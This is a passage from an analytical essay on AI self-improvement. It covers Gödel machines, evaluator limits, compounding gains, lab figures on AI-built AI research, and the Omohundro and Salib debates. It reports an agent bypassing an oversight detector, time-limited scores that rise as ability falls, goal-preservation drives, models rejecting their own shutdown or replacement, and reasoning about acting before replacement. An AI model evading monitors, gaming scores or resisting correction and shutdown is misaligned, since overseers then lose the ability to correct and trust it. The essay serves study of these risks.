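A quine reproduces its own source code exactly but has no means of analysing what that code does. If the multiplication model could read its own weights file, it would have billions of numbers and no indication of which ones cause it to lose a carry. Yampolskiy suggests that self-understanding may get harder as a system improves, since a more complex system may need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself. A system that could once analyse itself completely might then lose that ability. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp.

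Zhang and colleagues write that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of its structure, whereas a self-improving AI needs a model of how it processes inputs, makes mistakes and responds to changes. But their theorem about necessity concerns only source text. Simulation partly makes up for the lack of such a model, because running the code shows what it does with a particular input even if the program has no explanation of why.

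They leave open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual. The walking robot that modelled its own body is some evidence that it is gradual, because the robot's model of its damaged leg was inaccurate but still good enough for it to find a new gait.

### The Gödel machine

Simulation shows only what a program does within the time limit. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a machine that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile over its remaining lifetime. One part of its software works on its tasks while another searches for proofs. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect in its remaining lifetime. The axioms can describe the code that contains them for the same reason that a quine can print its own source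 code.

The proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine's software, together with a proof that

utility of running the rewrite now > utility of continuing to search

The proof specifies a time for the switch, because checking the proof takes a while and the machine's state keeps changing. If the check finishes before that time, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

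The Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that switching is better than continuing to search. Continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof already accounts for the possibility that a small improvement now would mean missing a larger one. Schmidhuber therefore calls the change globally optimal. This holds only relative to the machine's axioms and utility function. If the axioms misdescribe the environment, the machine could prove that a harmful change is a good one.

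The machine doesn't need to calculate either utility exactly. It might prove, for instance, that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time it takes to install the change. But finding the proof is impractical. The searcher runs programs that generate proofs, and gives each one a share of the time that shrinks rapidly with the program's length. If programs are written in binary, a 100-bit program gets about one part in 10³⁰. Schmidhuber proves that the search is as fast as possible up to a constant factor, but that factor can be as large as 10³⁰. The machine may later install a better searcher, but only after the original one has proved that the switch is worthwhile.

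Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Zhang and colleagues show that their program is equivalent to one if its evaluator is a proof checker and its modifier is a proof searcher, in that both make the same series of rewrites when they start from the same code. The Gödel machine's guarantee of optimality also applies to this version of the program, but not to versions with other evaluators.

### Why no evaluator can recognise every improvement

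Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable if a program could list the axioms and they are strong enough for arithmetic. A Gödel machine therefore has to skip any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Methods other than proof don't fully solve the problem, because of Rice's theorem. It states that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure that always finishes can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. "Performs better than the current version" is such a property.

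In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct, for any given evaluator, a program that it misjudges. Suppose that the current program scores 0 and the evaluator always returns a verdict on a proposed replacement. By Kleene's theorem, there is a candidate that runs the evaluator on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies. If the evaluator accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and is no improvement. If the evaluator rejects it, the candidate outputs 1 and would have been an improvement.

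Adding randomness to the evaluator doesn't help. If a randomized evaluator were right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate, an ordinary program could work through all the evaluator's possible coin flips and take the more likely verdict. That program would be a perfect evaluator after all. Keeping the evaluator's code secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists.

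An evaluator can err by approving bad changes or by rejecting good ones, and it can avoid one error by making more of the other. For example, an evaluator that rejects everything never approves a bad change. One that requires proof of improvement approves only real improvements, provided its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that any such evaluator misses infinitely many improvements.

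Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem covers functions with infinitely many inputs, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. This is a fair point, and programmers often prove useful facts about particular programs. He also says that if an improvement has no proof, humans can't do much about it either. That is too pessimistic, since people often adopt changes based on tests.

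A system can also get around Rice's theorem by evaluating a fixed number of candidates and running each for at most *T* steps. The evaluator can then find an improvement whenever one of the candidates is better within those limits. The contrary candidate can't finish in time because it has to run the evaluator, which takes more than *T* steps. Zhang and colleagues rely on the same restriction.

However, a score with a time limit can rise while the system gets worse. In an example based on a construction by Moser and colleagues, the first program solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for any to count. Each new version solves one more task fast enough to count but loses the ability to solve another altogether. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the program can solve only five tasks instead of ten. The evaluator was right about the time-limited score after every update.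 Occasional retests with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A self-improving system has to approve a successor that will itself approve further changes. The present system can't predict the decisions of a more capable successor, so it has to trust the successor's way of reasoning. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of trust *Vingean reflection*.

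Suppose that both systems act only on what they can prove, and that both use the same logic, Σ. The present system would like to show that whatever the successor proves is true. If Prov(*X*) means "Σ proves *X*", it needs Prov(*X*) → *X* for every statement *X*. Löb's theorem stands in the way. As stated in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), it is

if Σ ⊢ (Prov(*X*) → *X*), then Σ ⊢ *X*

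where ⊢ means "proves". Let *X* be "0 = 1". If Σ could prove that any statement it proves is true, it could prove this for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1. A consistent logic of this kind therefore can't prove its own soundness.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied this problem, the *Löbian obstacle*, in agents that approve successors much like themselves. An agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but each generation would then have to be weaker than the one before. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* examines one logical model in which simple approaches fail because they either prevent the agent from justifying even obviously safe rewrites or let it put off an important task forever, since each version can leave the task to the next.

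A system that only has to show that a change makes things no worse may avoid the obstacle. It could prove that a faster multiplication routine gives the same products as the old one without proving that its own reasoning is sound. Another option is to weaken the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) finds that the most popular logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and offers two logics that avoid it by relaxing the axioms.

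An agent can also reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs that certain agents that maximise expected utility never strictly prefer to modify themselves. The proofs assume that an agent's rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it reaches its decisions. One of them also assumes that the agent's separate decisions fit together well, and Demski and colleagues describe the resulting faith in its own choices as "bold and unjustifiable". Even without that problem, a proof that an agent is content to stay as it is doesn't show how it could approve a better successor.

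Zhang and colleagues require only approximate trust in the successor over the next *T* steps. In practice this means testing the successor, so the weakness of time-limited scores also applies here.

### Safety rules that a program can rewrite

A program that can rewrite all of its source code can rewrite any safety rule written there. An evaluator that rejects changes to the rule can't guarantee protection, because the evaluator is in the source code too and the program could change it first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no safety rule inside fully rewritable source code is guaranteed to remain in place. A guarantee requires something outside the program that it can't alter, such as hardware, a surrounding program or an institution.

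This corollary shows that some sequence of changes would remove the rule, but a given program might never make them. An evaluator can easily check that the new version leaves the rule's text and the evaluator's own text unchanged, and a program that always ran this check would keep both. The harder problem is that the rest of the new program might bypass the rule without changing its text. By Rice's theorem, no evaluator can rule this out for every possible program.

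Zhang and colleagues call human and institutional oversight the only natural outside boundary at present, although read-only storage would also fit their definition. Such a boundary can still fail if it depends on something the program controls. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents bypassed the hidden detector for invented tool calls in this way.

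## When one improvement makes the next one easier

The theorems about self-referential programs address whether a program can rewrite itself and recognise a good change, but not how much each change adds. A system could improve itself a hundred times and end up barely better than when it started if each gain is much smaller than the last.

### The multiplier between rounds

Suppose the first round of improvement makes a system better by a fraction *g*, and each later round gains *k* times as much as the one before. After *n* rounds, the system's performance has grown by a factor of

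(1 + *g*)(1 + *kg*)(1 + *k*²*g*) … (1 + *k*ⁿ⁻¹*g*)

Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions and makes the resulting program run faster. A compiler is itself a program, so it can process its own source code. He supposes that the first pass makes the compiler perhaps 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and that the gains soon reach zero. This gives a *k* of 3/20, or 0.15. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, the third would be 0.45 per cent, and the total would be about 24 per cent however many rounds followed.

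The gains run out because the faster compiler still applies the same optimisations as the slow one. It finishes sooner, but it is no better at finding ways to speed up code. With the same first gain of 20 per cent, other values of *k* lead to very different results:

| *k* | Gain in the second round | Growth after ten rounds | Growth after unlimited rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3% | 1.24 times | 1.24 times |
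| 0.9 | 18% | 3.4 times | 6.7 times |
| 1 | 20% | 6.2 times | No limit |
| 1.1 | 22% | 15.6 times | No limit |

The philosopher David Chalmers, whose argument Yampolskiy summarises, reasoned that if a machine can build a slightly more capable machine, enough generations will lead to superintelligence. He assumed that the ability to design the next machine rises in proportion to intelligence. This amounts to assuming that *k* never falls below 1, which is the point in dispute.

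Buying more memory raises performance once and leaves *k* unchanged, and Yampolskiy doesn't count it as recursive improvement. A faster kind of memory that the system designed itself would raise *k* only if that memory helped the system design the next improvement.

The multiplier compares rounds, so the pace in years also depends on how long each round takes. Suppose *k* is 1, the first round takes 12 months, and each 20 per cent gain in speed shortens the next round to match. The second round then takes 10 months and the third a little over eight, and in theory an unlimited number of rounds fits into six years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. No real system could go that far. Yampolskiy points out that physics limits computation,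 and that some problems, such as the game of checkers, already have a perfect solution that greater intelligence cannot improve. *k* could therefore stay above 1 only temporarily.

### What better self-knowledge can add

Suppose an agent improves itself only if it detects a fault, diagnoses the cause, writes a change that works and tests that change correctly. The numbers below are illustrative. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps did.

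| | Detection | Diagnosis | Working change | Correct test | Chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4.8% |
| With perfect detection | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 9.6% |
| With perfect detection and diagnosis | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 24% |

Perfect detection doubles the agent's success rate, from about five improvements in 100 attempts to about ten. Further gains must come from the other steps. Even an agent that always found its faults and their causes would fail in 76 attempts out of 100, because most of its changes wouldn't work and its test would reject some that did. The calculation leaves out harmful changes that pass the test, which could cancel some of the gains.

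Better self-knowledge therefore makes improvements more frequent. But they compound only if the changes the agent accepts keep raising its chances of success at one or more of the four steps, or make later changes larger or quicker. Raising those chances can increase the agent's success rate at most about 21-fold, from its starting value of 4.8 per cent to 100 per cent.

### How much AI now contributes to building AI

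AI companies have begun to publish figures on the share of their research and engineering that AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) contains several. All are self-reported, and they measure different things.

| What Anthropic measured | Earlier figure | Later figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3 times (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | About 52 times (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) | Timing, with correctness checks |
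| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Company records |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times that level (second quarter of 2026) | Company records |
| Staff output compared with using no AI | Not given | About 4 times (March 2026) | Median estimate of 130 employees |
| How often Claude chose a better next research step than a person | 51% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) | 64% (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | Another Claude model's judgement |

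The training-code test has the clearest evaluator. Claude receives working code and rewrites it to run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the test shows how well Claude finds and removes delays in a small program, not that Anthropic trains its full-size models 52 times faster.

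The test of research judgement used 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, so the human choices were worse than usual. Anthropic acknowledges that the scores can show whether models are improving, but not whether they have better judgement than researchers in general. It also says that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true gain in staff output was probably somewhat less than fourfold.

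In September 2026, Anthropic added a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). Claude counts as leading a task at AL4, where it can do most of the work from high-level instructions and people only supervise. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude investigate how staff carried them out. A separate Claude model then rated how automated each task was. The share of tasks that Claude led rose from under 1 per cent in February to about 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none of it was fully autonomous.

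OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Post-training is the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI's claim is self-reported too, and the company's 81-page system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks, doesn't mention the contribution.

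None of these figures measures how much faster AI research moves as a whole. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in an August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

Code output can rise eightfold while research speed less than doubles, because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose coding once took half of an engineer's time and now goes eight times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 0.56, of the original time, which makes it about 1.8 times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude began producing more code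 and human review became the constraint.

Staff estimates are also weak evidence of the overall speed-up. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The review cites earlier research in which METR found it difficult to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR also criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

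### Agents given an open research question

Most of Anthropic's measures cover tasks with a set goal, or work that people directed. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles what the model was built to handle. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings.

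Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale, giving one a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject).

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents gave up those hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, then wrote papers around the negative results. Each agent used less than half of its budget for model use.

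Each agent could send its draft paper to a reviewer, another copy of the model that saw only the paper. In fifteen rounds of review and revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither tried a fundamentally different approach. Finding the error was the main bottleneck in the puzzles that Tyen and colleagues studied, but here the reviewer found many of the faults and the agents could not come up with good enough fixes.

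Kirgis and colleagues suggest that reviews like these could serve as a training signal for better research, but they note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have produced the same results. To test whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones, they would need to give it good papers as well.

They also tried to have a model improve the research agents using a record of the agents' failures, but the record alone wasn't enough. After the pilot runs, they gave Claude Fable 5 the full logs and asked it to edit the scaffold so that the same failures would not recur. It gave too much weight to a single example and swapped rules and heuristics throughout the scaffold, and none of its changes seemed to address the underlying problems.

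Anthropic reports a much better result from another open-ended project, in which Claude agents investigated whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents recovered 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had recovered about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves, working for a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. These agents could also use a numerical score to see which experiments were working, whereas the agents in the NeurIPS test had to judge what would count as a good answer.

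Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold produced many of the same failures, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one company's model. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, leads a widely used index of model performance, but that doesn't show whether it would do better on these questions.

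It is also unclear how much these failures would slow AI progress. Anthropic argues that major new ideas are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, progress could speed up considerably while people still choose the problems.

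### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, estimate whether AI's help with research is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms.

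They measure each link in this loop by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. The strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities. In the form they use for their estimate, acceleration sustains itself if

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is the return to research effort, *e* is how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and *c* is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. If their product is below 1, the growth rate falls as the technology advances. If it equals 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising. The threshold works like *k* = 1 in the compiler example, except that progress below it slows without necessarily reaching a ceiling.

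To estimate *r*, the researchers divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so *r* is 1. For *c*, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has added roughly 6.5 points to the index. They assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, so *c* is 6.5. To reach the threshold, *e* must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

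Hardly any data exist on *e*, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, productivity has risen by about 9 per cent per point. That makes the loop's strength about 0.56, well below the threshold. They consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high, and a lower one would make the loop weaker.

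The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. One of the estimates they list is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold per year. The table shows the results of their formula for both growth rates, assuming research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point | Loop strength if AI makes research 4 times as productive | Loop strength if it makes research twice as productive |
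|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 times | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

If the tenfold estimate and the fourfold gain were both right, the loop would already sustain itself. But Anthropic said its research was not yet moving twice as fast, which makes that combination unlikely. It is reasonable to conclude from these figures that the loop does not yet sustain itself, though the figures are very uncertain.

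The calculation also averages over all 16 points, and the latest ones probably add more to research than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is strengthening and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. The estimate would be much firmer if the companies published how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents.

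Even a loop that crosses the threshold could stall. Suppose two algorithms, with efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂, both contribute to the cost of training. Overall efficiency *A* is then given by

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

If AI improves only the second algorithm, *A* can never exceed *A*₁. If the two begin equally efficient, even unlimited progress on the second can at most double *A*. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in Anthropic's training-code test. Research that depends on large experiments may have to wait for computing power, and some better algorithms show their full benefit only in larger training runs. Diminishing returns or a bottleneck of this kind could prevent the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good thought would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

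### A loop that runs through a company

A loop can meet this condition even when people and several AI systems share the work. Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices from test results that its model is poor at long multiplication. Several copies of the model write new exercises and carry out trial training runs, and another copy checks their code. Researchers choose which changes to include in the next full training run. The resulting model then takes over the old model's jobs and does them slightly better.

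This loop can compound even if no model in it describes or rewrites itself. Each participant needs only enough information for its own step. The copy that wrote the exercises may have no information about why the engineer wanted them, and it doesn't last long enough to benefit from them. If a model can't report its own tendencies, an engineer can look for them in test results. This is Yampolskiy's indirect recursive improvement, though he hesitates to call the human-AI version self-improvement because the scientists stay the same. Gains can still compound if enough of the work depends on the parts that improve.

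Anthropic can have a model of itself that none of its AI models has. Its automation measure, for example, represents how the company does research. Claude models rated the tasks, and the company decides what to do with the result.

Money can create another loop. A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more of the chips and data that help produce the next model. Even buying memory can then contribute to compounding, because each improvement pays for more of it. Cunningham and colleagues show that such loops add to the research loop, so the combination can pass the threshold when the research loop alone would not. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower. AI companies now also pay for much of their computing power with investors' money, so their spending depends partly on what investors expect future models to earn.

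People can slow such a loop at any step they control, but they see only part of the work done in it. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks and passes about 50 of them to human reviewers.

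## Whether a system that understands itself would choose to improve itself

In a company's improvement loop, the wish for a better model comes from people, not from knowledge of a fault. The multiplication model that expects to get nine products in ten wrong has a reason to change itself only if those errors hinder one of its goals. Some writers on AI risk argue that almost any goal would give a capable system such a reason. Others reply that a capable system would also see a good reason to refuse to improve itself. Both arguments apply even if the system only acts as if it had desires.

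### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that advanced systems of any design will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. He calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his 2008 talk, illustrates the reasoning with a chess-playing robot.

1. The robot chooses whatever actions best serve its goal of playing chess.
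2. Changing its own software or hardware is one such action. A more efficient algorithm helps in every later game, so it can be worth far more than any single good move.
3. A change that subtly altered the goal would last just as long. Judged by its present goal, the robot would then behave badly for the rest of its existence.
4. The robot therefore has reason to understand itself in detail before it changes anything.
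5. Its future versions will modify themselves too, so it also has reason to state its goal explicitly and protect it.

Omohundro allows three exceptions to the last step. A system might have an odd goal that refers to its own stored goal, such as keeping that stored value at zero. It might delete parts of a very large goal description to save space. Or it might adopt a desire for revenge, even if taking revenge would harm its other goals, and show this desire to its rivals, because a believable threat can deter an attack.

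Protecting a goal is different from correcting it. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* accepts that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, but not necessarily in ways people would like. Suppose the chess robot learns that its designers regret making it so single-minded. It has found a fault by their standard but not by its own, since becoming less single-minded would make it win fewer games.

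### What the argument assumes

The system's goals have to last long enough for a change to save more work than it takes to make. If writing a multiplication tool takes as much work as 20 long products, and the tool halves the work of each product, the system recovers the work of writing it after 40 products. A model that answers one question and keeps no memory has no later products on which to save work, unless its goal covers the work of other copies.

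Omohundro supports the assumption of stable goals with an argument from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend money travelling in circles forever and never end up better off. A system that examined itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies before anyone exploited them. But it could break the circle by dropping any one of the three preferences, and the argument doesn't determine which. A system with inconsistent goals might therefore change them considerably while making them consistent.

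The system also needs foresight, since it has to compare what it gives up now with benefits spread over its future. And it needs a self-model good enough to predict what a change will do, including to its goals. Current models fall well short of that. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predict their own habits poorly, and that training them to predict better changes the habits. Omohundro would reply that a capable system will work on its self-model because it has reason to, but that doesn't guarantee the system can learn what it needs to know.

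### Salib's reply

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, applies the usual case for fearing advanced AI to an AI that is considering building a better one. The case has three premises: a system can combine any level of ability with almost any goal; most goals give a capable system reason to preserve itself and gather resources; and alignment, or giving a system the goals its maker intends, is difficult. None of these premises requires the maker to be human, so a smarter successor could threaten the original just as a smarter AI could threaten people.

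An AI that copies its goal into a successor can still end up competing with that successor. Salib considers a machine whose training rewarded it for each paper clip it made. A more capable successor given the same rule is rewarded only for the clips it makes itself, so the two machines compete for the same steel.

The original could instead arrange for itself and its successor to share a single reward. Salib answers that training often produces goals that differ from what it rewarded, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each. During training there were always more chests than keys. When researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. In the same way, the original may have learned to value bending metal into clips, while its successor discovers that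 casting is faster and learns to value that. The successor would then be an improvement by the shared reward but a failure by the original's own goal. The original can't copy that goal into its successor, because the goal is spread across billions of weights it can't interpret.

Whether a system holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing this risk, improving itself and aligning a successor. Salib thinks the order listed here is the most likely, because each ability seems to require most of the one before it. The system would then see the risk before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

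A system might be able to improve itself without having thought about what it could lose. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score without any apparent grasp of its own goals. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model diagnosed its own failure, edited the weights behind it with no further training, and did better on problems it had not seen. Salib reasonably excludes systems with no model of their own goals, since he is answering an argument about rational agents, but his conclusion therefore covers only deliberate self-improvement.

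### Weighing the gain against the risk

Omohundro and Salib can both be read as making claims about the same calculation. Let the value of staying unchanged, by the system's present goals, be 1. A change would make the system more effective by a fraction *g*, but has a probability *d* of replacing its goals, in which case the result is worth nothing to the present system. If the only alternative is never to change, the change is worthwhile when

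(1 − *d*)(1 + *g*) > 1, or *d* < *g* / (1 + *g*)

The system should accept a risk of up to about 17 per cent that its successor will ignore its goals for a gain of 20 per cent, and up to 90 per cent for a tenfold gain. This poses a problem for Salib's argument, because a machine that only wants as many paper clips as possible would take very large gambles. The acceptable risk is lower if the successor would work against the original's goals rather than ignore them.

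Salib's better answer is that the system can wait. Suppose that it could make the same change safely once it had solved alignment, but that there is a probability *w* of losing its chance in the meantime and staying as it is. Leaving aside what the delay itself costs, waiting is worth (1 − *w*)(1 + *g*) + *w*, so the system should go ahead now only if

*d* < *w* × *g* / (1 + *g*)

This is the earlier limit multiplied by *w*. If the system has a one in ten chance of losing its opportunity, the highest risk it should accept for a tenfold gain falls from 90 per cent to 9 per cent.

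### Small changes and verified successors

Many improvements barely affect a system's goals. A calculator tool would correct the multiplication model's answers without changing its weights, and a faster chip would run the same weights. Salib calls improving one's hardware a relatively limited and low-risk strategy, though he adds that it might require a semiconductor factory and that a mind running vastly faster could develop new priorities. His argument is much stronger against retraining than against tools, notes or modest gains in speed, and the self-improving agents described earlier mostly changed their scaffolds.

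A system could also try a change and undo it if its goals shifted. In reply to a similar suggestion, Salib, posting as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, said that the changed system would have the new goals and so wouldn't want to go back. This is a good objection if the changed system controls the decision. But the original could test a modified copy and decide whether to switch to it, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps old agents in an archive. The original would then depend on its tests to reveal a change of goals. The risk would also grow with each change. If each of 100 changes had a 0.5 per cent chance of altering the system's goals, the chance of at least one alteration would be about 39 per cent.

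If the original could verify its successor's goals, *d* would be close to zero, and the reason Salib gives for a system not to improve itself would disappear. He accepts this, and adds that a system might gladly let a perfectly aligned successor replace it. Proof can provide some of that assurance, within the limits set by the Löbian obstacle. Verification would probably be easier for a system with a short, explicit goal than for one whose goals are complicated and buried in its weights. But people have most reason to fear a simple goal pursued single-mindedly, and a successor that shared such a goal would be aligned with its maker without being aligned with humanity.

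### Rivals and replacement

Competition raises *w*. A system that waits may fall behind another that doesn't, so each could have reason to take a risk that all of them would prefer to avoid. Salib thinks AIs could escape this trap more easily than people can. Few systems would be able to improve themselves at first. They might show one another their code to prove their intentions, and exact copies could predict each other's choices.

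Such an agreement wouldn't bind the companies that build the systems. Salib notes that people would probably keep developing better models and stop running the old ones. He counts this as another reason for AIs to want human progress to slow, but it could equally be a reason for a system to act before it is replaced. AI companies now replace their leading models every few months, so a model with lasting goals of its own could hardly count on a long pause to solve alignment.

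### What the system takes itself to be

Salib's argument depends mainly on whether a system's goals survive, not on whether the system does. A machine that valued paper clips whoever made them could accept a better clip-maker as its replacement, while one that valued only the clips it made itself would treat even an exact copy as a rival. Salib expects the second kind to be more common, because training rewards a system for what it does itself. But both goals lead to the same behaviour during training, and by his own account of misgeneralisation a system could learn either.

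Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested how much a model's answers depend on what "I" refers to. They trained five open models to describe themselves in one of several ways, for example as their weights, their family of models or their goal. The training dialogues contained no preferences or intentions. They then asked each model whether it would approve its own shutdown and hand its work to a substitute that could do it equally well. The table shows average approval rates.

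| What the model was taught it is | Identical substitute | Unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |

Models taught that they were their weights usually accepted a substitute if it had the same weights and rejected it otherwise. Models taught that they were their model family became more willing to approve changes to anything except the family. Hao and Ho also report that when they gave such models control over a successor, the models tended to build it as a continuation of themselves. A system that regards its successor as itself has little of the fear that Salib describes, even if the successor's goals have drifted.

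These were written choices in invented situations. The scenarios on modification and substitution also ruled out any difference in performance, so they show what models tried to keep but not how large an improvement would lead them to give it up.

### Two effects of better self-knowledge

The calculation depends on the system's own estimates of *g* and *d*, and a better self-model can change both. Suppose the system could make any of ten changes, each with a gain of 20 per cent, and believes each has a 10 per cent chance of altering its goals. That is below the 17 per cent limit, so if it sees no point in waiting, it makes all ten. With a better self-model, it would learn that one change is certain to alter its goals and the others are harmless, so it would make only the other nine.

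A second agent believes that each of ten possible changes has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous, so it makes none. When it understands itself better, it can tell that three are dangerous and seven are harmless, and it makes the seven. Better self-knowledge has made the first agent more cautious and the second less cautious.

Diagnosis can also lead a system to choose safer changes. If the multiplication model finds only that it is bad at arithmetic, it might choose broad retraining, but if it finds that it loses carries, it might just use a calculator. Partial self-knowledge could still be worse than none if it shows the model which weights to edit for better arithmetic but not what else those weights do.

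### Improvement on instruction

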